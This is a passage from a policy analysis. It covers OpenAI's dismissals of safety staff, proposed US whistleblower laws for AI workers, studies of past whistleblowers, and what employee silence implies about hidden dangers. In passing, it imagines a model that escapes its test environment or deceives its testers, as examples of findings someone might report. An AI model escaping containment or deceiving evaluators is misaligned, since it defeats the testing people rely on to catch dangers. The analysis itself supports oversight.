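In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as The Information first reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK.

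Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast that June, and the blogger thezvi summarised it in *OpenAI #8*. According to that summary, Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and research secrets well enough against foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so.

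The leak OpenAI cited was a planning document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers about six months before his dismissal. He says he had removed the confidential parts first. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, a date that he says his team had already made public. OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming during the investigation, and it objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy.

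The age of the document is the most informative detail. A company normally acts on a serious leak when it finds it. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI found this one by going through all his communications, after he had already annoyed management. Employers can find some breach in almost anyone's messages if they read enough of them, so a breach found this way is weaker evidence of the real motive than one that started the inquiry. In the 2026 case, by contrast, the inquiry seems to have begun with a published article.

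Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. If so, the memo contributed to the dismissal even if the leak was real. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Some facts help the company. An inquiry into leaks could explain why OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time, but the memo cannot. Aschenbrenner lost his job shortly before his equity was due to vest, but OpenAI still offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. The timing gave OpenAI leverage to keep him silent, but it is little evidence of whether the memo caused his dismissal.

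Nearly all the detail about the dismissal comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an interest in describing it favorably to himself. He said several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that his outside conversations about AI policy were within OpenAI's norms. Signed statements from even a few of them would make his case much stronger, especially if they also covered the document he shared.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

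The third case involved no alleged leak. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

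Outsiders can conclude very little from this. Her opposition to the product gave somebody a possible motive to remove her, but senior staff often oppose product launches, and some of those who do also mistreat colleagues. Companies keep discrimination complaints confidential to protect everyone involved, so OpenAI's silence about the details has almost no value as evidence.

The order of events would help most. If the colleague complained about her before she began to object to the product, nobody can have invented the complaint to punish her for objecting. If the complaint came afterwards, it might still be true, but it would matter whether the people who judged it were the ones she had been arguing with.

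Even if she could prove that her employer fired her for her objections, she might lose in court, because opposing a lawful product is not usually a protected disclosure in California.

### Why a dismissal frightens people who did nothing wrong

Colleagues rarely learn the true reason for a dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI employees could see that three people who worked on safety had suddenly gone, and that at least two of them had worked closely with outsiders. A security guard had taken Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". She has an interest in saying so, but a cautious employee could easily reach the same conclusion on their own.

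Uncertainty about the rule makes this worse. If OpenAI had announced that staff may not discuss work in disappearing messages, employees could have changed one setting and carried on as before. When they don't know what the offence was, the safe course is to avoid everything the three did, including things the company wants done. Korbak's successor as METR's contact might send every answer through a lawyer. METR would still have an official contact but would learn less, and so have less to tell the public.

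A justified dismissal can deter colleagues as much as a vindictive one if they cannot tell the two apart, so their fear is not evidence that OpenAI retaliated. An employer acting in good faith should still try to limit that fear. It could tell staff which rule applied and give examples of permitted contact with evaluators, without saying anything about the individuals. The three asked for much the same thing in their letter.

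### Why a company still has to enforce its rules

AI companies do face leaks and theft. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The dismissals came eight days before the arrest, so it cannot have prompted them, although Free Press Journal describes them as following it. OpenAI may already have suspected that someone was listening.

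Exempting safety researchers from confidentiality rules would probably backfire. Thezvi quotes a 2024 reply to the Right to Warn letter in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that companies had let their staff talk freely about AI risk, and even supported it, on the understanding that they did not share confidential information. Achiam may exaggerate how free they were, but executives who expect safety researchers to leak can keep them out of the most sensitive projects, where danger may first appear.

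Safety staff also handle information that could help an attacker, so a company that let them ignore its procedures would be negligent. But it has to apply the same rules equally strictly to everyone, including the people it finds useful. Otherwise it can easily use its security policy to remove critics.

### Facts that would settle each case

Most of the missing evidence is in OpenAI's files. The table lists what would help most for each person.

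| Person | Evidence needed | Would support OpenAI | Would support the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | His messages to METR and the agreed terms of its investigation | He sent material outside the terms, or used a banned channel | He kept to the terms and used the usual channels |
| Balesni | The materials he shared and any approval for sharing them | They contained secrets that nobody had cleared | Executives had approved them, or they contained nothing sensitive |
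| Wang | E-mail logs and her request to the IT department | She opened several messages or delayed reporting it | She opened one message and reported it within minutes |
| Aschenbrenner | The shared document and notes of the dismissal meeting | The document contained real secrets, and the memo played no part | The notes mention the security memo as a reason |
| The executive | The dates of the complaint and of her objections, and the investigation file | The complaint came first and had good evidence | It came after her objections and had little support |

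For all five, it would also help to know who first proposed the dismissal and how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rule. If OpenAI had only warned others for the same breach, the dismissal could still be retaliation.

Some of the evidence exists outside OpenAI. METR could say whether Korbak gave it anything it had not expected, though it depends on AI companies for access and may be reluctant to take sides. Greenblatt could describe the Signal chats, but if the messages were automatically deleted, the company and the public would have to rely on his memory and the researchers'.

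A letter from 20 members of Congress cannot force OpenAI to answer, but a lawsuit could force it to hand over documents, although an arbitration agreement might keep them out of public view. The quickest fair method would probably be for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to appoint an outside investigator whom both sides accept. The three researchers addressed their own letter to that committee, among others. The investigator could read the messages, logs and policies in confidence, so OpenAI would not have to make any trade secrets public. The investigator would publish only whether each researcher broke a written rule and whether OpenAI had punished others for the same thing.

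## Proposed whistleblower laws for AI workers

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed several laws to protect AI workers who report dangers. The most developed is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect private-sector employees who report a serious AI danger, in some cases even if nobody has broken a law.

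### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. A month later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version, H.R. 3460, went to the Education and Workforce Committee.

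On 24 June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried another route by filing amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. But filing an amendment is easy, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 200 for that day. Like the rest, this one was left to "lie on the table", which means senators may call it up for a vote or ignore it.

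In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page draft with a section on whistleblowers. They had not formally introduced it by July, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Grassley and Coons would then have to reintroduce their bill, but they could correct the text first.

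A less noticed bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, has got further, passing the Senate on 21 May 2026. It would amend the existing law on defence contractors to cover "a protected individual" instead of only certain employees. Several leading AI companies work with the Department of Defense, so the bill could help their staff, although it was not written for them.

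### Whom a bill protects

S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. For example, it would cover an engineer who works on a chatbot's shopping features, whom California's SB 53 probably leaves out. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill partly because of this broader coverage.

The bill also covers employers that don't develop AI, because it defines an "employer" as almost anyone in business who pays a person for work. A bank employee who reported that the bank's lending software broke federal discrimination law would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI.

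Outside testers are the main omission. They often work for a separate organisation that examines models under an unpaid partnership with the AI company, so the company does not employ them. S. 1792 would bar the testers' organisation from dismissing a researcher for taking a finding to Congress. But the AI company could still cut off the organisation's access to its models, which might be a stronger deterrent.

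*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) proposes covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would also widen "employer" to include a company that can influence that person's work through a contract. The paper cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on shareholder fraud, under which more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases were dismissed, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress had to amend that law in 2010.

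A company might respond by giving evaluators less access, since it isn't required to give any. This is a good reason for the bill to state that companies may end a partnership for any motive except retaliation. The problem would be smaller under the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to undergo outside audits.

### Which dangers count

An employee could report three things under S. 1792:

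- a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI
- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The security clause fits the weak access controls that William Saunders described at OpenAI. It requires no evidence that anyone would be hurt. But it concerns a person acquiring the technology, so it probably does not cover a model that escapes by itself.

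Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Under this test, insider evidence is more likely to qualify than opinion. A result showing that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon could qualify. A researcher's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade probably could not, because it doesn't identify a particular failure that leads to the harm.

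The words "failure to appropriately respond" are new in federal whistleblower law, and they could weaken protection for the first person to report a problem. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model can get out of its test environment and tells a manager the same afternoon. The company has not yet had time to respond, so its lawyers could argue that the researcher reported no violation. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security before the 2026 break-in would have had a stronger claim if they had complained again after the executives turned them down.

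Gitau and colleagues want to delete the phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. They overstate the burden a little, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. The phrase does serve to make the violation something the employer did. But a company that responded well has no need to punish the person who warned it, so deleting the phrase would do very little harm to good employers.

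The Great American AI Act is less clear about whether it protects reports of lawful dangers. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law, with no separate clause on security lapses. But it also protects disclosures "under" two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. If that cross-reference covers private employees, they could report a lawful danger without having to show that the company had responded badly. They might also gain the right to refuse an illegal order, which S. 1792 lacks. A company would argue that the two paragraphs apply only to government staff. Writing the danger standard out in full would be much safer, as Obernolte's own H.R. 3460 was meant to do for the House.

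Neither text clearly covers reports of state law violations. Gitau and colleagues would extend coverage to violations of state AI laws, because states have been passing such laws faster than Congress. Without that change, a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules would have to rely on California law for protection.

### Who may receive a report

Under S. 1792, employees may report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to act, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. They do not have to report internally first. The colleague must be "working for the employer", which may not cover outside directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to OpenAI's board, so the bill should name directors explicitly.

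Congress is the recipient most likely to make evidence public. An agency may keep a report confidential for years, but the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read a test result aloud on the Senate floor. An employee could therefore stay within the law and still have some hope of informing the public, although the senator would decide whether to disclose the evidence.

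The bill does not protect a report to a journalist, an outside scientist or the general public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information in any of these cases:

1. The person reported through an official channel, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
2. The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
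3. The person reasonably believes that official reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Supporters of whistleblower laws for AI workers argue mainly that AI companies themselves describe the technology as unprecedented and risky. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could move quickly as long as staff could warn the public about dangers.

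Legal protection for whistleblowers who go public has been called unprecedented in the United States, which is true at most of private employees. Federal employees already have a version of it. One case involved Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, who had told The Washington Post about a shortage of officers. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. The protection does not cover classified information or disclosures that a statute specifically forbids.

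The third condition is too loose. Every respondent in AIWI's survey of AI company staff had little or no confidence in the government's response. If that belief is reasonable, nearly everyone could skip the official channels. A better rule would require a report to a government office and a fixed wait of perhaps 30 days, except in an emergency. It should protect only disclosures about what the company did and what its tests found.

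Congress could also add qualified evaluators to the list of recipients. The Great American AI Act would license outside auditors. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditors would have to refer it to the Attorney General within seven days. Letting insiders talk to those auditors would get their evidence to someone able to check it, with much less risk to trade secrets than publication.

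### Contracts and arbitration

S. 1792 would override nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports, but only for disclosures that the bill protects. Under the bill, no contract may waive or alter "the rights and remedies provided for in this section". A company could not use an NDA to punish a worker for reporting to Congress, but it could still enforce the same NDA, or a non-disparagement clause, over an interview with a newspaper.

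The bill also has no effect on a contract until someone tests it. An employee who reads a broad secrecy clause and stays silent never learns that the company could not have enforced it. Sayidali and colleagues list this as one of three main gaps in the federal proposals, along with the lack of protection for unpaid outside testers and the uncertain treatment of equity. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal even to maintain an agreement that someone could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report, modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule against impeding whistleblowers.

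The SEC can enforce its rule without waiting for a victim to complain. S. 1792 relies on complaints from people who have suffered retaliation, but workers silenced by a clause usually have not suffered any. Banning such clauses would therefore achieve little unless an agency could also impose fines, which Gitau and colleagues propose separately.

An employee could take a retaliation claim to the Department of Labor and then to open court, even if their contract required arbitration. The proposed provision does not clearly stop a company from starting its own arbitration against an employee, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. A court might treat such an arbitration as retaliation if it followed a protected report, but drafters could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

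Trade-secret law leaves another gap. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and the existing federal immunity for giving trade secrets to officials applies to reports of suspected violations of the law. An employee who gives officials test results about a danger that breaks no law might be protected from dismissal under the bill but still be sued over the documents. Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

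### What a whistleblower could win

An employee who won under S. 1792 would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill's rules on proof would be as favourable to employees as California's.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act may give employees only 90 days to file a complaint, much less time than supporters think. Employees must complain to the Department of Labor before they can sue, and the bill borrows the procedures for that complaint from an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. Someone who waited four months could lose the claim. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* puts the minimum at three years, but that limit applies to lawsuits, which employees can file if the department has not decided their complaint within 180 days. The Great American AI Act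 has the same wording. Either text could avoid the problem by stating its own deadline for complaints.

Neither bill mentions equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put Anthropic engineers' median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay, half of it equity, would lose about $1.1 million over two years out of work. If a court counted only the cash half and doubled it, the award would be about the same. Doubling could therefore make up for the missing equity, but not for a rise in its value or a clawback of what the engineer had already earned.

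Courts might cover those losses under the bill's other remedies. Sayidali and colleagues would prefer the bill to list equity clawbacks explicitly as a form of retaliation. The list should also include exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI threatened in 2024.

**Visas.** Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them. Gitau and colleagues propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending, because winning two years later is little help to someone who has had to leave the country.

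**Penalties.** S. 1792 has no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. An AI developer would take a fine that large seriously. But the bill covers nearly every employer, so a retailer with $500 billion in revenue could be fined $5 billion for demoting one whistleblower. The fine should either apply only to companies that develop advanced AI or have a fixed upper limit.

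They also propose prison terms of up to one year for managers who knowingly retaliate, or five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. They call the second an aggravated offence, but it would cover the typical AI safety case. The threat might deter managers, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and a milder penalty that officials actually used would probably deter more.

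Two further suggestions would help employees sooner. One is a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. The other is a court order that keeps the employee in the job during the case.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft | Changes Gitau and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Current and former employees and contractors | Same | Add outside testers |
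| Lawful dangers | Yes, after a poor response | Unclear | Remove the condition about the response |
| Security lapses | Yes, for state-of-the-art AI | Not expressly | None |
| Press and public | No | No | Yes, under conditions |
| Contracts | Cannot waive the bill's protections | Same | Ban terms that discourage reports |
| Remedies | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Same | Add equity, fines, criminal penalties and visa protection |
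| State AI laws | Remain in force | Blocks those on model development for three years | Protect reports of breaches |

### Objections from both sides

The companies' main objection is that whistleblower protections put trade secrets at risk. This objection is fairly weak against S. 1792 as written because the bill, like SB 53, protects only reports to colleagues and officials. OnLabor takes the risk seriously but thinks the bill handles it well. The objection is stronger against the proposed right to go public, and it has some force against protecting reports to Congress, because members may reveal what they learn.

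Employers could also object to the bill's breadth. Almost every large business now uses AI, so the unfair claims that worried SB 53's sponsors could arise in any industry. A 90-day presumption would encourage such claims. Congress could address this objection by applying the presumption only to reports about advanced AI, where outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn of a danger.

Opposition is narrower than the companies' lobbying might suggest. According to the Institute for Law & AI's site, the investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, who both tend to favour innovation over regulation, reacted well to California's whistleblower bill. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that S. 1792 made no concessions to industry and could at most be faulted for not going far enough.

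The strongest criticism of the Great American AI Act comes from people who want regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. The act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

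The draft would leave general employment laws in place, including New York's protection for people who report dangers that break no law, but it might override SB 53. If SB 53's safety rules were overridden, California's general whistleblower law would no longer protect employees who report breaches of them. The draft would replace some of those rules with federal ones and protect people who report breaches of the federal rules. But if its cross-reference on dangers that break no law failed in court, some safety researchers in California would have less protection than they have now. Whistleblower groups wrote to Congress in December 2025 to support S. 1792 and oppose such federal overrides.

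State legislators have also made proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* describes an Illinois bill, HB 3506, that would bar large developers from enforcing any agreement that stops employees from reporting critical risks. A New York bill, S1169, also includes whistleblower provisions. A federal override of state law could limit both bills.

### What 30 whistleblowers went through

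Legal protection helps only if people use it, and there is little research on what makes them report. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND looked for evidence in past cases for their paper *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent roughly one and a half to three hours on each case, recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud was the most common subject, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20%.

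At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Because people tend to describe their own motives favorably, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when they were unsure. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to gain large rewards, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

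Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including unjust dismissal in 20–30% of cases. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. Four people received death threats. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblowers had doubted beforehand that reporting would achieve anything. This doubt was about as common as fear of retaliation, and a law that only protects people from their employers would not address it.

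Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Where the length of the wrongdoing was known, it typically lasted about three years, which is long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models.

These figures do not measure how common retaliation is, because the lists contain only well-known cases. Suppose employers retaliate in 20% of cases, but those cases are five times as likely to become well known. Retaliation would then appear in about 56% of the listed cases, almost exactly the lower figure Beri and Baker found. Even if the lists were representative, with a sample of 30 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 39% to 73%.

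The sample contains no one who stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had known of the wrongdoing and said nothing, but found too little to publish. Without that comparison, nobody can tell from these cases whether better protection would have produced more reports. Most of the cases also involve wrongdoing such as fraud, while an AI researcher may worry about something that is legal and has not happened yet.

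### Paying for reports

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of penalties, like the 10–30% the SEC pays. Their cases provide little evidence on whether this works, because only four of the 30 people in them used a procedure that could have paid them. The main support for the recommendation is economic theory, experiments in which payment made people more likely to report, and the SEC's record. Research is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

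S. 1792 offers whistleblowers no rewards. Giving them a percentage of fines would not reward those who report dangers that break no law, because there would be no fine to share. To reward such reports, Congress would have to pay fixed awards from public money or from a levy on AI companies. Someone would then have to judge the value of a warning about a disaster that might never have happened.

Awards set as a percentage of the penalty would suit the Great American AI Act better. A large developer that broke its main audit rules could owe up to $1 million for every day of the violation. After 60 days the penalty could reach $60 million, and the SEC's terms, which award 10–30%, would give a whistleblower $6–18 million, several times the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Waiting another month would add $3–9 million to the award, so any such scheme should pay less to people who delay without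 good reason, as the SEC's does.

Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid 47 people, though many of those awards were for tips from earlier years. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if officials rarely act on them. Weak tips still take time to read, however, and a false accusation can damage a company before anyone rejects it. Beri and Baker advise introducing rewards gradually, because companies could use a very generous scheme as an argument against accepting audits.

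Financial rewards for AI whistleblowers look less urgent than protection. Most whistleblowers in the sample acted with no prospect of payment, and an engineer who can keep their job and equity needs compensation much less.

### The office that receives reports

S. 1792 lists people who may receive a report but does not assign anyone to investigate it. The Department of Labor would decide whether an employer had retaliated but would not have to determine whether the model was dangerous, so an employee could win the case even if the danger remained.

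Beri and Baker recommend a central office for the whole industry. It should accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website, have enough staff to read them, and protect its own computers. They also want it to publicise its work, for example through compulsory training at AI companies, because the SEC's scheme started slowly when few people knew of it. They suggest witness protection for whistleblowers in physical danger.

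An especially useful proposal for AI is an advice service that helps people judge whether they have reasonable cause for concern. AI rules are new, so a researcher may not know whether a worrying result violates them. Written advice that a concern was reasonable would also make it harder for an employer to dispute that later. The service should be separate from the investigators, so that asking a question does not start a case.

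The office's success will probably depend on its staffing. Critics of the SEC's scheme say that 30–50 people handle its tips, which comes to 500–830 tips per person each year. Checking a claim that a model deceived its testers could take a specialist a week or more. At that pace, one person could check about 45 claims a year, so the office would need engineers who can quickly pick out the serious ones.

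The body that investigates workers' claims would need power to demand test results and logs. The Great American AI Act would write into law a Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Department of Commerce, with technical staff and access to full audit reports. The center could check insiders' claims, but it would also have to promote American leadership in AI, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news about American companies. It would be safer to let the center's engineers do the testing and leave the decision to investigate with the Attorney General or an independent office.

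Beri and Baker concentrate on attracting tips and say much less about what happens after an office has checked one. For the evidence to reach other scientists, the law has to require publication. It could require the office to publish, say within 90 days of confirming a danger, what the test showed and what the company did about it, leaving out the whistleblower's identity and any detail that would help an attacker. By contrast, the Great American AI Act exempts from public records requests the audit reports that the government receives.

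## Estimating how much evidence stays inside

How much any of these laws would achieve depends on how much evidence AI company staff now keep to themselves. Nobody can count this hidden evidence directly, but outsiders can work out what silence implies under different assumptions and look at what people said after restrictions loosened.

### What silence tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company is hiding a serious danger. If it is, 20 employees know, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the public. If there is no danger, nobody speaks. These numbers are illustrative.

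Each employee who knows of a danger has a 95% chance of staying silent, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Among 1,000 companies like this one, about 100 would be hiding a danger, and at about 36 of those nobody would speak. Nobody would speak at the other 900 either, because there is nothing to reveal. So about 36 of the 936 silent companies, or 3.8%, would be hiding a danger. An outsider who hears nothing from a company would therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is hiding a danger from 10% to about 3.8%.

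If each employee has only a 1% chance of speaking, all 20 stay silent about 82% of the time even when the danger is real. The same calculation then gives 8.3%, so the outsider has learned very little. The table shows this case and some others.

| Assumptions | Chance of a hidden danger if nobody speaks |
|---|---|
| 20 people know, and each has a 5% chance of speaking | 3.8% |
| 20 people know, and each has a 1% chance | 8.3% |
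| 4 people know, and each has a 5% chance | 8.3% |
| 20 people know, with a 5% chance on average, but a shared fear may silence them all | 5.9% |
| 20 people know, but they all speak or all stay silent, with a 5% chance of speaking | 9.5% |
| 20 people know, each has a 5% chance, and false alarms are possible | 4.6% |

When only four people know about a finding, outsiders can infer about as little from silence as when 20 people know but are afraid to speak. A company may have good security reasons for keeping a test result within a small team, but outsiders should then be less reassured by silence.

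The fourth and fifth rows drop the assumption that people decide independently. Colleagues at one company have the same lawyers and executives and hear about the same dismissals. In the fourth row, there is an even chance that everyone is too frightened to speak. Otherwise each person has a 10% chance of speaking, so the average chance is still 5%. Silence is less reassuring than in the first row because shared fear could explain all of it. If the 20 always act together, they tell an outsider no more than one person would.

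People can also encourage each other to speak, as when two colleagues publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic. This gives a warning more support but does not make silence more informative, because somebody still has to speak first.

In the last row, each of the 20 people has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when there is no danger. This hardly changes what an outsider can infer from silence, but it makes a warning much weaker evidence. A single warning would prove the danger was real if there were no false alarms, whereas here hearing from at least one person raises the outsider's estimate only from 10% to about 28%.

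Safe companies get less credit for their employees' silence when staff are afraid to talk. The credit is substantial in the first row but almost zero in the second. A company that wants the public to trust it therefore has a selfish reason to let staff speak.

All these results depend heavily on the chance that a person who knows of a danger will speak. Nobody has measured that chance at an AI company, but economists have studied how people's willingness to speak changes when the law weakens their NDAs.

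### What changed when three states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence comes from *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022). The paper studies laws that took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020, after #MeToo had exposed how companies used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. The laws stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. California's was the broadest, covering any unlawful act in the workplace and contracts already signed. All three laws also banned retaliation, and none removed protection for trade secrets.

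To see whether people became more open, Sockin and his co-authors used about 3.7 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where staff anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer, and checked whether the gap between them changed more in the three states than elsewhere. The share of workers covered by NDAs ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Simply comparing reviews before and after the laws would have been misleading, because the three states passed other measures against harassment at about the same time.

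In an industry with average use of NDAs, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common. The section on an employer's drawbacks grew 8% longer, while the section on its advantages did not grow. People who left poor reviews were also 23% less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid.

The result closest to whistleblowing is that mentions of harassment and similar abuse rose by 22%, though only from 1.9% of reviews to about 2.3%. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version of the study in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives that version's slightly larger estimates, a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

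The lower ratings more likely reflect greater honesty than worse workplaces. An early draft of another study, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If that result holds up, counting disclosures will understate the value of such laws, since employers who expect staff to talk may fix problems first.

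The evidence on reports to government is weaker. Sockin and colleagues found 26% more sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. But the data did not identify the industry, so they could not separate the effect of narrower NDAs from that of the states' other harassment laws. Workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but that figure was too uncertain to rule out no change, and the COVID-19 pandemic had also given workers new hazards to complain about.

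Journalists seem to have learned more too. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) tracked press coverage of 2,293 companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three laws, companies headquartered in those states each received about one extra article a year, compared with an average of about 16. The increase came from news about subjects such as lawsuits and crime, while financial news did not detectably change. More articles cited employees or anonymous sources, and coverage became more negative. Share prices reacted more strongly to the negative articles, so investors were apparently learning something new.

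Holstead and colleagues did not compare industries by their use of NDAs, so other changes in the three states might explain part of their result. But the result is consistent with the Glassdoor study, which used different data and a stricter method.

### What this implies for AI companies

These laws left in place most of the secrecy that matters for AI danger. They freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, but a dangerous test result may not involve anything illegal and may also be a trade secret. California's law has applied to AI companies in the state since 2019, so their staff were already free to talk about unlawful conduct when OpenAI was still using its harsh exit agreements.

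Glassdoor reviewers also risk much less than AI whistleblowers. They can usually stay anonymous, although more than 100 employers have sued the site to find out who wrote reviews. The measured effect is therefore smaller than it might be for people who have to give their names. But a researcher with $2 million in equity and a rare specialism has more to lose than most reviewers, and might stay silent even after the law changes. Holstead and her co-authors found a clear increase in non-financial news only at companies with larger workforces, where a source is harder to identify, so a change in the law may help less when only a handful of people saw a test.

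Suppose, nevertheless, that a similar law made AI staff 22% more likely to speak, the same as the rise in mentions of harassment. In the first example, each person's chance of speaking would rise from 5% to 6.1%, and silence would lower the estimate to 3.1% instead of 3.8%. If each person's chance started at 1%, silence would lower the estimate to 8.0% instead of 8.3%. That increase would bring out some extra warnings but would hardly change what an outsider can infer from silence. Frightened staff would have to become several times more willing to speak before silence became reassuring.

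Press coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before the state laws took effect, and Sockin and his co-authors attribute roughly 20–30% of the changes in ratings and job-title concealment to that coverage. An AI whistleblower law would probably achieve less if few engineers had heard of it than if its first case were well publicised.

The Glassdoor study also supports the point that secrecy hurts safe companies. After the laws took effect, average ratings varied more between employers in the same labour market, so job seekers could more easily tell good employers from bad ones. The estimates of this spread are noisy, but the same logic applies to AI, where a careful developer and a reckless one look much the same from outside if neither lets its staff talk.

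### The survey behind the 82% figure

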